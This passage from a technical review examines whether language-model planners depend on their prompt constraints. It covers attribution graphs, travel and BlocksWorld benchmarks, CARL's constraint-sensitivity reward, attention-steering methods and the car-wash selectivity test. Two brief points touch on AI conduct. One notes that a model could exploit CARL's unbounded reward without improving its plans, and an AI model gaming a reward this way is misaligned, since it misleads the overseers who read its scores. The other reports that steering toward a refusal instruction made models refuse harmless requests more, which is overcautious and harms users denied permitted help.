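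The lower success rate on long plans also doesn't show that the model lost track. If each step is right with probability 0.85, a two-step plan succeeds 72% of the time and an eight-step plan only 27% of the time. The question's score and the success rate will both fall with length, but for unrelated reasons. One result, from the fine-tuned models on BlocksWorld, fits Xie and colleagues' view better. The question's score rose between the second and fourth steps, and the models did best at the fourth. Compounding errors can't explain an improvement with length, although the training examples might.

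A better test would be to give the model the first half of a plan, change the goal in the question, and let the model finish. If the model still attends to the goal, it should finish the plan differently, so the question should have a large direct effect.

### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, offer a way to include influence that passes through earlier output. Their method, CAGE, can use the scores from many existing attribution methods:

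1. For each part of the output, score every part of the prompt and every earlier part of the output.
2. Replace negative scores with zero, then divide the rest by their sum, so that the influences on each part of the output add up to 1.
3. Treat these shares as arrows in a graph. To find the influence of a prompt component along a path, multiply the shares on that path. Then add up all the paths.

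Here are invented shares for the plan to stack A on B.

| Part of the plan | Share from the rules | Share from the question | Share from "pick up A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up A" | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| "Stack A on B" | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

The rules have a direct share of 0.01 in the stacking step. They also contribute indirectly, through their 0.60 share in picking up A, which has a 0.80 share in the stacking step. Their total share is 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.49. The question's total share is 0.19 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.51.

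Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the usual practice of adding up only direct scores, using five attribution methods and four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted among the useful ones. They measured coverage, the share of useful sentences whose attribution was within 50% of an equal portion. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. With a simple method that replaces one sentence at a time, CAGE raised coverage on Llama 3 8B from 0.262 to 0.437.

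This measure assumes that the useful sentences matter equally, but the model may not weight them equally. It also gives an even spread a higher score, and combining many paths may even out the shares whether or not the model's reasoning did.

They also ran deletion tests on these problems, on lists of facts and on multi-step questions. In all 80 comparisons in the main results, deleting the sentences that CAGE ranked highest lowered the probability of the original output more than deleting those ranked highest by direct scores. The average improvement was 16% on the arithmetic problems and 11% on the other two tasks. Some of the methods use the same replacement text for scoring and testing, which makes their results partly circular. But this applies equally to the versions with and without the graph, so the improvement is good evidence that indirect influence matters.

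Walker and Ewetz didn't test CAGE on planning, and two of its features make it awkward for questions about constraints. Its shares always add up to 1, so they don't show how strong the influence was. If blanking the rules and blanking the question each change a probability by only 0.001, and nothing else matters, each gets a share of 0.5. CAGE would give the prompt substantial credit even if the model would have written almost the same plan without it. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides components that make the original output less likely, such as the rules in Qwen2-7B's prompt, though Walker and Ewetz found that keeping the negative scores made the results worse.

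Multiplying shares can also connect unrelated influences. Suppose the rules lead a model to write "pick up" instead of "grab", while the question determines which block it names. If the next step depends only on the block, the rules had no effect on that step, but the graph would still attribute part of it to them.

The simplest way for a developer to check whether the rules changed the plan is still to remove them and generate several new plans. Xie and colleagues did this with one new plan per problem. CAGE may be more useful afterwards, for finding the step where the rules affected the plan.

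### The benchmarks in 2026

Published results for OpenAI's o1 on TravelPlanner differ. Xie and colleagues reported a success rate of 15.6%, while *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported 10.0%. Both teams used o1-preview, the version available in September 2024, although the abstract of Xie and colleagues' paper calls it o1. Both also gave the model the travel information in advance. Xie and colleagues tested it on 180 requests, so 15.6% is 28 successful plans, and 10.0% of the same number would be 18. Chance and differences in the prompts could explain a gap of that size.

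Hao and colleagues had the model translate each request into code instead of choosing the plan itself. A solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of formal conditions, then found a plan that met the conditions in the code. This greatly raised the pass rate, to 93.9% on the 1,000 test requests. Once a budget is in the code, any plan the solver returns must stay within it, although the model may still translate the request incorrectly.

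Without that help, TravelPlanner remains difficult for some newer models. In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash had a final pass rate of 15.3% with ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions, and 51.5% with another method, MemP. In April 2026, *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*, a table on the benchmark-results website Wizwand, listed GPT-5-Chat at 38.68% with a direct prompt. That figure is second-hand, and differences in set-up make all these rates hard to compare with those from 2024.

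A newer travel benchmark, *TREK* (2026), gives more detail about where plans fail. GPT-5.6, the strongest model tested, recognised 97.0% of impossible requests but wrote a fully feasible plan for only 46.2% of 533 solvable ones. Its plans were physically executable in 86.3% of cases but met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs in only 50.7%. Meeting the traveller's requirements is therefore still the main difficulty, as it was in 2024, but these figures don't distinguish between ignoring a requirement and trying to meet it and failing.

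In 2024, o1-preview solved nearly 100% of standard BlocksWorld problems in results presented by Xie and colleagues, according to The Decoder's *Even OpenAI's o1-preview fails at travel planning*. But doing well under familiar rules is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar ones. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one sentence to each of 100 BlocksWorld problems, such as a requirement to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. The extra constraint often halved the success rate, and even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, did about 30% worse.

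Some of this loss occurs because the constraints make the problems harder, not because the agents neglect them. In one of their examples, reversing a stack of two blocks takes four steps, but the rule about the yellow block raises this to six. Another constraint makes the problem impossible. A fairer comparison would match constrained problems with unconstrained ones that need equally long plans.

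Huang and colleagues also replaced the names of the blocks and actions with nonsense words. Models that wrote plans directly did far worse after this change, even without an extra constraint, which suggests that they had partly memorised BlocksWorld. This is consistent with what Xie and colleagues found after fine-tuning, although Huang's models had presumably seen BlocksWorld in their ordinary training data. A test on the standard rules may therefore overstate how much a model relies on the rules in its prompt.

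Constraints can also arrive during a conversation. In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 307 household tasks and revealed a constraint only after a plan had violated it. A model asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might suggest an iron, learn that there isn't one, and have to find another method. On average, the models violated already revealed constraints about 0.8 times per task.

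GPT-5 did best, completing 67.75% of tasks. Its plans met every constraint in 89.58% of tasks, and most of its failures were plans that met the constraints but were impractical, unsafe or unlikely to work. The gap between meeting the constraints and completing the task was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which met every constraint in 91.21% of tasks but completed only 34.53%.

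## Training a model to depend on its constraints

Xie and colleagues' low scores suggested that planning agents break constraints because the constraints barely affect their plans. If so, making a model depend more on its constraints should reduce violations. *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning of a planner rewards valid plans. CARL adds a second reward that increases with how much the model's output changes when its constraints are deleted.

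### The two rewards and one training step

reward = task reward + α × constraint reward

The task reward is 1 if the plan passes the benchmark's checks and 0 if it fails. The constraint reward is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

constraint reward = Σ over plans y of P(y given the full prompt) × ln [ P(y given the full prompt) / P(y given the prompt without constraints) ]

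The constraint reward is 0 if deleting the constraints changes no probability, and it has no upper limit. Qi and colleagues weight this reward by α, which they set to 0.001.

Suppose a model chooses between a $450 hotel and a $780 hotel. It picks the cheaper one with probability 0.2 when the request doesn't mention a budget and 0.8 when the budget is $500. The constraint reward is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) = 0.83.

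A real request allows far too many plans to add up, so CARL estimates the divergence from the plans that the model writes. One training step goes like this:

1. The model writes eight plans for each of 64 requests, or 512 plans in all.
2. The benchmark's program gives each plan a task reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each plan with the other plans for the same request, by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If three of the eight plans pass, each of those gets +1.29 and each failed plan gets −0.77.
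4. The model reads each plan once more after a prompt without the constraints, which gives the probabilities of the same tokens in that case. It writes no new plans.
5. The algorithm estimates the divergence from the two sets of probabilities and multiplies it by 0.001. It also computes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.
6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the plans that passed more probable, the failed ones less probable, and the divergence larger.

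If all eight plans for a request fail, step 3 gives them all a zero, so the model learns nothing from the task reward. The divergence can still change the model. Qi and colleagues think this explains why CARL helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model that ordinary fine-tuning couldn't teach to plan at all.

The additional pass in step 4 increased the time per training step by only about 10%, from 406 to 446 seconds. Using sixteen plans per request instead of eight in ordinary fine-tuning took 674 seconds per training step and raised BlocksWorld accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

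### Results on three benchmarks

Besides BlocksWorld and TravelPlanner, Qi and colleagues used T-Eval, which tests how well a model plans the use of software tools, for example to find and book a meeting room. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's planned steps that are correct with the share of the correct steps it included. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

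| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning | CARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, final pass rate | 2.2% | 45.0% | 56.1% |
| BlocksWorld, problems solved | 31.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| T-Eval, F1 score | 84.2 | 87.3 | 88.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. On TravelPlanner it accounts for 42.8 of the 53.9 points between the first and last columns, so the fair measure of the constraint reward is the remaining 11.1 points, an increase from 81 to 101 successful plans out of 180. On BlocksWorld the reward added 17 problems out of 500, or 3.4 points. If the results with and without the reward are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±5 points on BlocksWorld, which includes zero, and about ±10 points on TravelPlanner, which narrowly excludes it. Neither interval includes variation between training runs.

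The results for other models make chance a less likely explanation. On BlocksWorld, CARL beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 7.0 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both of which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It also did better with two other training algorithms.

A model can reach a similar score on TravelPlanner without this reward. *Planner-R1* (2025) reports a final pass rate of 56.9% on the 1,000 test requests, 2.7 times GPT-5's rate, after training a 32-billion-parameter model with detailed rewards for partial progress. A high TravelPlanner score alone is therefore not evidence that a model was trained to depend on constraints. The Planner-R1 model used tools and was four times as large as the one trained with this reward, so the two results don't show which reward is better.

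### The reward for a wrong change

The constraint reward depends on how much the output changes, whether or not the change is correct. Here are three invented models choosing between the same two hotels.

| Model | Picks the $450 hotel without a budget | Picks it with a $500 budget | Average task reward with the budget | Constraint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.83 |
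| C | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |

Model B spends more when given a budget, yet it gets the same constraint reward as model A, and only their task rewards differ. Model C stays within budget as often as model A but gets no constraint reward, because it picks the cheap hotel even when no budget is given. It could earn some by picking the expensive hotel whenever a request mentions no budget, but that would not help anyone.

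Qi and colleagues tried several ways of measuring the change, and their results fit this reading. The version that used the signed difference in log-probability solved 76.6% of BlocksWorld problems. The version that used the absolute difference, which treats a plan the same whether the constraints made it more or less probable, solved 76.0%. Including the direction of the change in the constraint reward made little difference, presumably because the task reward already supplied it.

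A third version squared the differences. After about 120 steps, its constraint reward rose sharply and its task reward collapsed, and the final model solved one of 500 problems. With the usual measure, values of α up to 0.005 still helped, but raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 also pushed accuracy far below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the same danger with a nearly identical reward for models that answer questions about pictures. They hid 60% of each picture and rewarded the model when this changed the probability of its answer. With a suitable weight on this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9%. Doubling that weight lowered it to 34.4%. A larger model trained without extra safeguards began to write words unrelated to the question. They also advise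 against blacking out the whole picture, because this rewards the model for attending to a picture regardless of what it contains. Deleting a whole budget sentence carries a similar risk, since a model could learn to react to the mention of a budget without using the amount.

The danger arises partly because the divergence has no upper limit. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) gives this as a reason not to maximise a KL divergence directly when training models to avoid shortcuts. If a plan has probability 0.8 with the constraints, lowering its probability without them from 0.2 to 0.0002 raises the log of the ratio between them from 1.4 to 8.3, without changing the plan. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit this and rely on the penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent it. In their main experiments, the constraint reward stayed within a narrow range.

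### Attribution after training on attribution

Qi and colleagues also used ablation to measure attribution scores for the constraints in 180 TravelPlanner requests and 200 BlocksWorld problems. Models that performed better on the tasks had higher attribution scores, and CARL produced higher scores than ordinary fine-tuning. The whole distribution shifted upward, so the increase didn't come from a few extreme cases. Qi and colleagues conclude that the performance gains come from greater sensitivity to constraints.

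CARL's training reward and the attribution score measure almost the same quantity, since both compare the probabilities of a plan with and without the constraints. A higher score after training shows that the optimisation worked, but it is little evidence of why the plans got better.

Training models to raise a score can make that score much weaker evidence that they use their constraints. Suppose, as an invented example, that before any such training, 80% of models that use their constraints properly score high, compared with 20% of models that don't. A high score is then four times as likely from a model that uses its constraints properly. Now suppose that training every model to raise its score increases these figures to 95% and 90%. A high score is then only 1.06 times as likely from a model that uses its constraints properly, so it is almost useless for distinguishing the two groups.

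One of Qi and colleagues' examples shows how the score can rise without a better choice of hotel. A traveller wants a week in Texas, preferably in entire homes, with four kinds of food. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model lists the names of hotels and restaurants. After CARL, it adds each hotel's price, room type and house rules, and each restaurant's cuisine. Words like "Entire home/apt" probably become less likely when the request doesn't mention room types, so writing them raises both the reward and the attribution score, even if the model would have booked the same place. Writing the details down may also help the model check its choices, and in this example the CARL plan satisfied the request.

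The rise in scores from ordinary fine-tuning is better evidence, since that training had no constraint reward, but it shows only that scores and performance rose together. Xie and colleagues' fine-tuned models improved greatly on BlocksWorld while the rules' scores stayed small or negative, so a model can become a much better planner without a high score.

Deleting the constraints at test time would have the same flaw as the attribution scores, because CARL trains the model to react to that deletion. Changing a constraint, such as lowering the budget, would be a fairer test. The closest result Qi and colleagues report is on TripCraft, a harder travel benchmark that the models hadn't trained on. The original Qwen3-8B met all the hard constraints in 14.8% of its plans, compared with 21.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on TravelPlanner and 25.7% after CARL. Hardly any plans passed every check,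 though, and the rate after CARL was 1.1%.

### Which part of the prompt to mask

The best evidence that constraints matter to CARL's gains comes from varying which part of the prompt the algorithm leaves out when it computes the reward. Every model received the complete BlocksWorld prompt at test time.

| Part removed to compute the reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary fine-tuning) | 73.8% |
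| Constraints | 77.2% |
| Goal | 70.4% |
| Both | 71.2% |

Rewarding sensitivity to just any part of the prompt does not seem to be enough. Rewarding sensitivity to removing the goal did worse than using no such reward, and 6.8 points worse than rewarding sensitivity to removing the constraints, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance in the test set.

Qi and colleagues suggest that a prompt without a goal no longer defines a task, which makes the comparison noisy, whereas a prompt without constraints can still lead to a valid plan. Alternatively, removing the goal may change the probabilities much more than removing the constraints does, which would make the constraint reward much larger at the same α. Qi and colleagues had already found that too large a reward ruins the model. Choosing α for each row so that the average reward is equal would remove this difference. Adding a row for an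 irrelevant passage would show whether the benefit is specific to constraints.

The improvement on TravelPlanner was also not limited to the constraints that CARL removes, which are those stated in the request, such as the budget and the cuisine. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, CARL reduced the number of plans that broke a stated constraint from 92 to 73. But it reduced the number that broke an unstated commonsense constraint proportionally more, from 46 to 33. The model may have become more careful in general. The additional reward may also have helped it explore different plans during training, with the task reward then reinforcing the good ones.

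I think it is reasonable to conclude from the task scores and the masking test that rewarding dependence on constraints improves plans.

 They leave open whether the model now reads each constraint more accurately or plans better for some other reason.

### Fixed rules and limits that vary

In Qi and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1, a large model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 98.2% of the BlocksWorld problems but satisfied only 12.2% of the TravelPlanner requests. BlocksWorld's rules never change, but travel budgets vary, so the results suggest that a model can be excellent with familiar rules and still handle new limits badly.

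But the two benchmarks differ in other ways. A travel plan has many more parts, and a mistake in any of them makes it fail. Counted one at a time, DeepSeek-R1 met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, which never change, and 51.7% of the hard constraints, which vary. Yet only 22.2% of its plans met all eight commonsense constraints, while 41.7% met all the hard ones. If each of eight constraints has an independent 80.6% chance of being met, a plan meets them all only 18% of the time. Limits that vary do seem harder for the model, but much of its low pass rate comes from having so many conditions to meet at once.

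Training shows the difference between commonsense and hard constraints more clearly, as it did with GPT-4o. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning raised the share of Qwen3-8B's plans that met every commonsense constraint from 7.8% to 74.4%, and the share that met every hard constraint from 27.8% to 48.9%.

### Steering attention toward instructions

Other researchers strengthen instructions while the model is running, without training it. In each layer of a language model, components called attention heads decide how much weight to give every earlier token, and the weights in each head add up to 1. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, describe SpotLight, which lets a user mark part of a prompt and makes sure that it gets a minimum share of this weight. If the current share is below the target, every marked token's weight is multiplied by

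target share / current share

and the head then rescales all its weights to add up to 1. With a target of 0.1 and a current share of 0.02, the marked tokens' weights go up fivefold. After rescaling, their share is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.98) = 0.093. If the share is already above the target, SpotLight does nothing.

The researchers tested SpotLight with seven models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. SpotLight raised the share of prompts for which a model followed every instruction by 26% on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 42% to 51%. In five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by 9.3% with SpotLight and by 18.2% without it. SpotLight also improved answers to questions based on several paragraphs, but the researchers had marked the relevant facts, which gave the models a strong hint.

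The side effects resemble those of too large a constraint reward. An extreme target made the output incoherent. In a test where the system prompt told models to refuse harmful requests, a higher target also made them refuse harmless requests more often. Generation needed more memory and took longer, going from 3.7 to 4.9 seconds per IFEval prompt for Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler method, InstABoost, which multiplies the weight of every instruction token by the same number before rescaling. They argue that instructions compete with the rest of the prompt for influence, so a moderate boost helps the model follow them, but too large a boost suppresses details it needs. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B on four groups of tasks.

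| Task | No instruction | Instruction only | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 4.3% | 69.3% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adopting an AI persona | 16.0% | 86.0% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Answering questions | 59.0% | 62.5% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Avoiding toxic language | 5.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |

SpotLight did best on emotions but had the more serious side effect. The researchers told the model to sound sad and asked it to define art. With SpotLight's target set to 0.4, the model described its sadness and never answered the question. It still talked about art with InstABoost's multiplier set to 19.

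A token's influence depends on more than its attention weight. Each head multiplies that weight by a value vector, which carries the information the head takes from the token. If one token has a weight of 0.4 and its value adds 0.1 to the score of a possible next word, it contributes 0.04. Another with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0.9 contributes 0.09, although it gets a quarter of the attention. V-Steer, the method that Zeng, Lee and colleagues present in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), therefore changes the values and leaves the attention weights alone. It also avoids the slowdown from editing the full table of attention weights, which Zeng, Lee and colleagues put at up to 2.4 times. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) explains that such editing is incompatible with the fast software that normally computes attention.

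V-Steer was tested on prompts where the system's instruction contradicts the user's, for example when the system asks for English and the user asks for French. The method finds the attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first word of the answer. In those heads, it strengthens the system's instruction and weakens the user's. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system's instruction 4.9% of the time without help, 31.7% when the prompt added that the model must always follow that instruction, and 92.0% with V-Steer.

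They also used the method in reverse, to lower compliance with an instruction. The user gave two conflicting instructions, one attributed to someone senior, such as a CEO, and the other to someone junior. Weakening the senior person's instruction and strengthening the other reduced Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the senior person's instruction from 42.1% to 14.9%.

Steering supports the causal claim behind CARL more directly than CARL's own results do in one respect. Training changes a model in many ways at once, but steering changes neither the model's weights nor the wording of the prompt. When compliance rises under steering, the likely reason is that the marked text has a stronger influence. The emotion tasks also distinguish using an instruction from merely complying with it, because the model rarely sounded sad or angry without being told to.

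A boost could make up for some other fault, such as a confusing instruction, so the improvement doesn't show that weak influence caused the original failures. These tasks also differ from planning a trip within a budget, where more attention to "$500" won't correct an error in adding up the bill. Venkateswaran and Contractor found no improvement for broad requirements such as being helpful. They also leave open what happens when someone emphasises unimportant text, which would show how much of the benefit depends on marking the right words.

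## The car-wash question: removing a constraint to see whether the answer changes

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four answered that he should walk, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. The company Opper later asked 53 models the same question, and only five answered "drive" in all ten runs. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* also reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people answered "drive", a higher rate than 48 of the models.

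The car-wash question depends on the unstated constraint that the car has to be at the car wash. Li and colleagues built their paper around this question and have revised the paper heavily since March 2026. Qi and colleagues' training reward counted any change in a model's output after they deleted the constraints, whereas Li and colleagues require the answer to reverse when the constraint no longer applies.

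### What "drive" leaves open

Like the $450 hotel, "drive" can be the right answer for the wrong reason. A model might associate cars with driving, or default to whichever option seems less likely to go wrong.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the question 20 times, inside a long prompt from a working product. Six answers recommended driving, but only two of those mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Another five answers mentioned this but did not recommend driving.

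Most tests of this kind score each question by itself, so they can't detect this problem. *BrainBench* (2026), for example, reports 40% average accuracy on brainteasers with an implicit physical constraint.

### Selectivity

Li and colleagues write each scenario in two versions. In the Active version the constraint applies, and in the Removed version one fact is changed so that it doesn't. In an invented example for the car wash, the Active version would include "My car is at home" and the Removed version would include "My car is at the car wash". The goal, the 50-metre distance and the two options stay the same, but the right answer changes from "drive" to "walk".

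selectivity = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model makes the constrained choice ("drive") in the Active version, and p(R) is how often it does so in the Removed version. Selectivity is 1 if the model always chooses "drive" in the Active version and never in the Removed version, and 0 if it chooses "drive" equally often in both.

Ordinary accuracy on questions with a constraint is just p(A). Accuracy on the Removed versions is 1 − p(R), so the average over both versions is

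paired accuracy = (p(A) + 1 − p(R))/2 = (1 + selectivity)/2

Subtracting this from ordinary accuracy gives the amount by which ordinary accuracy overstates paired performance:

p(A) − paired accuracy = (p(A) + p(R) − 1)/2 = [p(R) − (1 − p(A))]/2

In the last form, the overstatement is half the difference between two error rates. The model applies an absent constraint at rate p(R) and misses a present one at rate 1 − p(A).

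Claude Opus 4.6 made the constrained choice in 100% of its answers to the Active versions and 18% of its answers to the Removed ones. Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its paired accuracy is 0.91, so its perfect ordinary score overstates its paired performance by 0.09. For a model that always answers "drive", the overstatement would be 0.5. An overstatement of zero doesn't mean a model performs well, though. A model that makes the constrained choice in 70% of Active answers and 30% of Removed ones makes both errors equally often, so its ordinary and paired accuracy are both only 0.7.

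### A constraint that shifts the decision and one that settles it

Before testing pairs on a larger scale, Li and colleagues looked at how the distance and the constraint combine. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and measured a decision score:

s = ln P("walk") − ln P("drive")

A positive score favours walking. The researchers varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once with a car wash as the destination and once with a coffee shop. The distance is irrelevant for the car wash, but for the coffee shop the score should fall as the distance grows, because people walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one.

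If the constraint settled the decision, the car-wash curve would be flat and well below zero, because the model would prefer driving just as strongly at 10 metres as at 100 kilometres. Instead, the car-wash curves sloped like the coffee-shop curves but were lower by a roughly constant amount, so distance still influenced the preference even when the car had to come along. The March version of the paper gives these figures for six of the models.

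| Model | Score at 10 m | Distance at which "drive" takes over | Average shift from the coffee-shop curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | about 800 m | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.9 | about 2 km | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.8 | about 1 km | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.0 | about 1.5 km | −7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | about 1 km | −13.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | about 3 km | −1.9 |

The shifts are large. A shift of −13.4 divides the odds of walking by about 660,000, yet at 10 metres Qwen3.5-27B still gave walking 11 times the probability of driving. Similarly, in the $560 hotel example, the budget lowered the bill but not by enough. Whether the car-wash constraint appears to matter therefore depends on the measure, since it greatly changes the log-odds of walking but not the number of right answers at 10 metres.

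These models also answer correctly when the car wash is 5 kilometres away, but apparently for the wrong reason. They would get a perfect score on a benchmark that used only long distances.

The answers are right as long as the curve stays below zero, even if it isn't flat. The March version reports something like this for a traveller who has to move a sofa, where Qwen3-4B favoured the feasible option at every distance. So the method can detect a constraint that outweighs distance throughout, which makes the car-wash result harder to dismiss as an artefact.

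But the coffee-shop and car-wash questions differ in more than the constraint. The mention of a car could shift the curve by itself, although when Li and colleagues masked single words for Qwen3-4B, "car" seemed to favour walking. They also measured the score at a fixed marker ("Final:"), so the models could not reason first.

The team's older benchmark, HOB, which has 500 everyday questions, provides further evidence that the cue and the constraint compete. For 19 scenarios, it includes strong, medium and weak versions of the same misleading cue. Average accuracy over 14 models was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium one and 84.3% with the weak one. This matched comparison suggests the opposite of the March version's conclusion that competition between the two was not the bottleneck. That version had compared unmatched scenarios and found no consistent trend.

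### The same comparison with different replacement texts

In the March version's abstract, Li and colleagues said that distance has 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. To get these ratios, they replaced either the phrase about the distance or the phrase about the goal ("get my car washed") and measured how much the score changed. They then divided the change for distance by the change for the goal, ignoring signs. They tried replacing each phrase with a mask, a neutral phrase and a phrase that contradicts the original, partly to guard against models reacting to unnatural input. The published ratios use the contradicting phrases. The neutral ratios below come from dividing the rounded changes in score that the paper lists.

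| Model | Effect of replacing the goal, neutral | Effect of replacing the goal, contradicting | Distance/goal ratio, neutral | Distance/goal ratio, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +7.5 | +3.5 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.7 | +0.8 | 7.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.9 | +0.7 | 19.0 | 32.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.9 | −0.4 | 6.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.3 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.6 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 14.4 |

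With neutral text, the range is 1.2 to 19. Both ranges cover the six models that answered "walk" but not the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B. The revised paper therefore treats the comparison as qualitative only.

The contradicting phrases probably inflate the ratio because contradicting the distance is a bigger change than contradicting the goal. Replacing "just 100 m away" with a neutral phrase removes a reason to walk, but replacing it with a long distance also adds a reason to drive. For Qwen3-4B, the neutral phrase moved the score by −14.9 and the contradicting one by −30.3. Contradicting the goal removes the reason to drive but adds little reason to walk. The ratio is also unstable when the goal's effect is close to zero, as with Qwen3-8B, whose ratio of 38 comes from dividing by 0.8.

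The signs of the score changes are more interesting than the ratios. If a model uses the constraint, replacing the goal should raise the score, because it removes the reason to drive. The score rose for all six models with neutral text, for four with contradicting text, and for only three with a mask. Someone who used only the mask might conclude that half of these models respond to the constraint in the wrong direction.

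Replacing the goal with neutral text moved Qwen3.5-27B's score by only 2.3, whereas changing the destination to a coffee shop moved it by 13.4 on average. The likely reason is that the prompt still mentions a car wash after the goal phrase is removed, so the model can guess why the person is going. Similarly, if a prompt states a budget more than once, deleting one mention understates the budget's influence.

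### Building 100 pairs that differ in one fact

HOB already had a version of each scenario without the constraint, but the rewrites changed other details too. In one family, the traveller needs a car wash before a road trip in the original and needs to pick up a gift card for a friend's birthday in the rewrite. If the model's answer changes, the birthday or the gift card could be responsible rather than the missing constraint. The two versions differed in length by 10.2 words on average, and only 4 of the 100 pairs that Li and colleagues audited met the standards they later set.

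They therefore built a new set, CORE-100. Each edit must change only one fact, alter the length by at most two words, keep the wording at least 80% similar, and reverse the action that people prefer. The average difference in length fell to 0.25 words.

To validate the pairs, 20 trained annotators chose actions in each round without seeing two versions of the same scenario. Every version got five ratings, and a pair passed only if the raters clearly preferred one action in each version. Two auditors then compared the versions side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed both checks. Some failed because the constraint was doubtful. For example, one assumed that jewellery shops don't replace watch batteries, but many do.

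Because of this filtering, the results describe clear-cut cases. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the human score of 0.867 is optimistic, because they used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep.

### Ten models on CORE-100

In July 2026, ten models had to choose between two actions, with each prompt sampled seven times. A simple program read the answers, so no second model had to interpret them.

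| Model | Constrained choice, Active | Constrained choice, Removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
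| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is first by ordinary accuracy but fourth by selectivity, while DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 beats Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B on the Active versions but falls behind both when the Removed versions also count. With only 100 scenarios, a selectivity of about 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.07, so the order of the top few models could easily change, but Llama 4 Scout is unlikely to catch up with them.

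All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a present one. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, Opus 4.6 most often chose the constrained action both with and without the constraint. There was no scenario in which it usually missed a constraint that applied.

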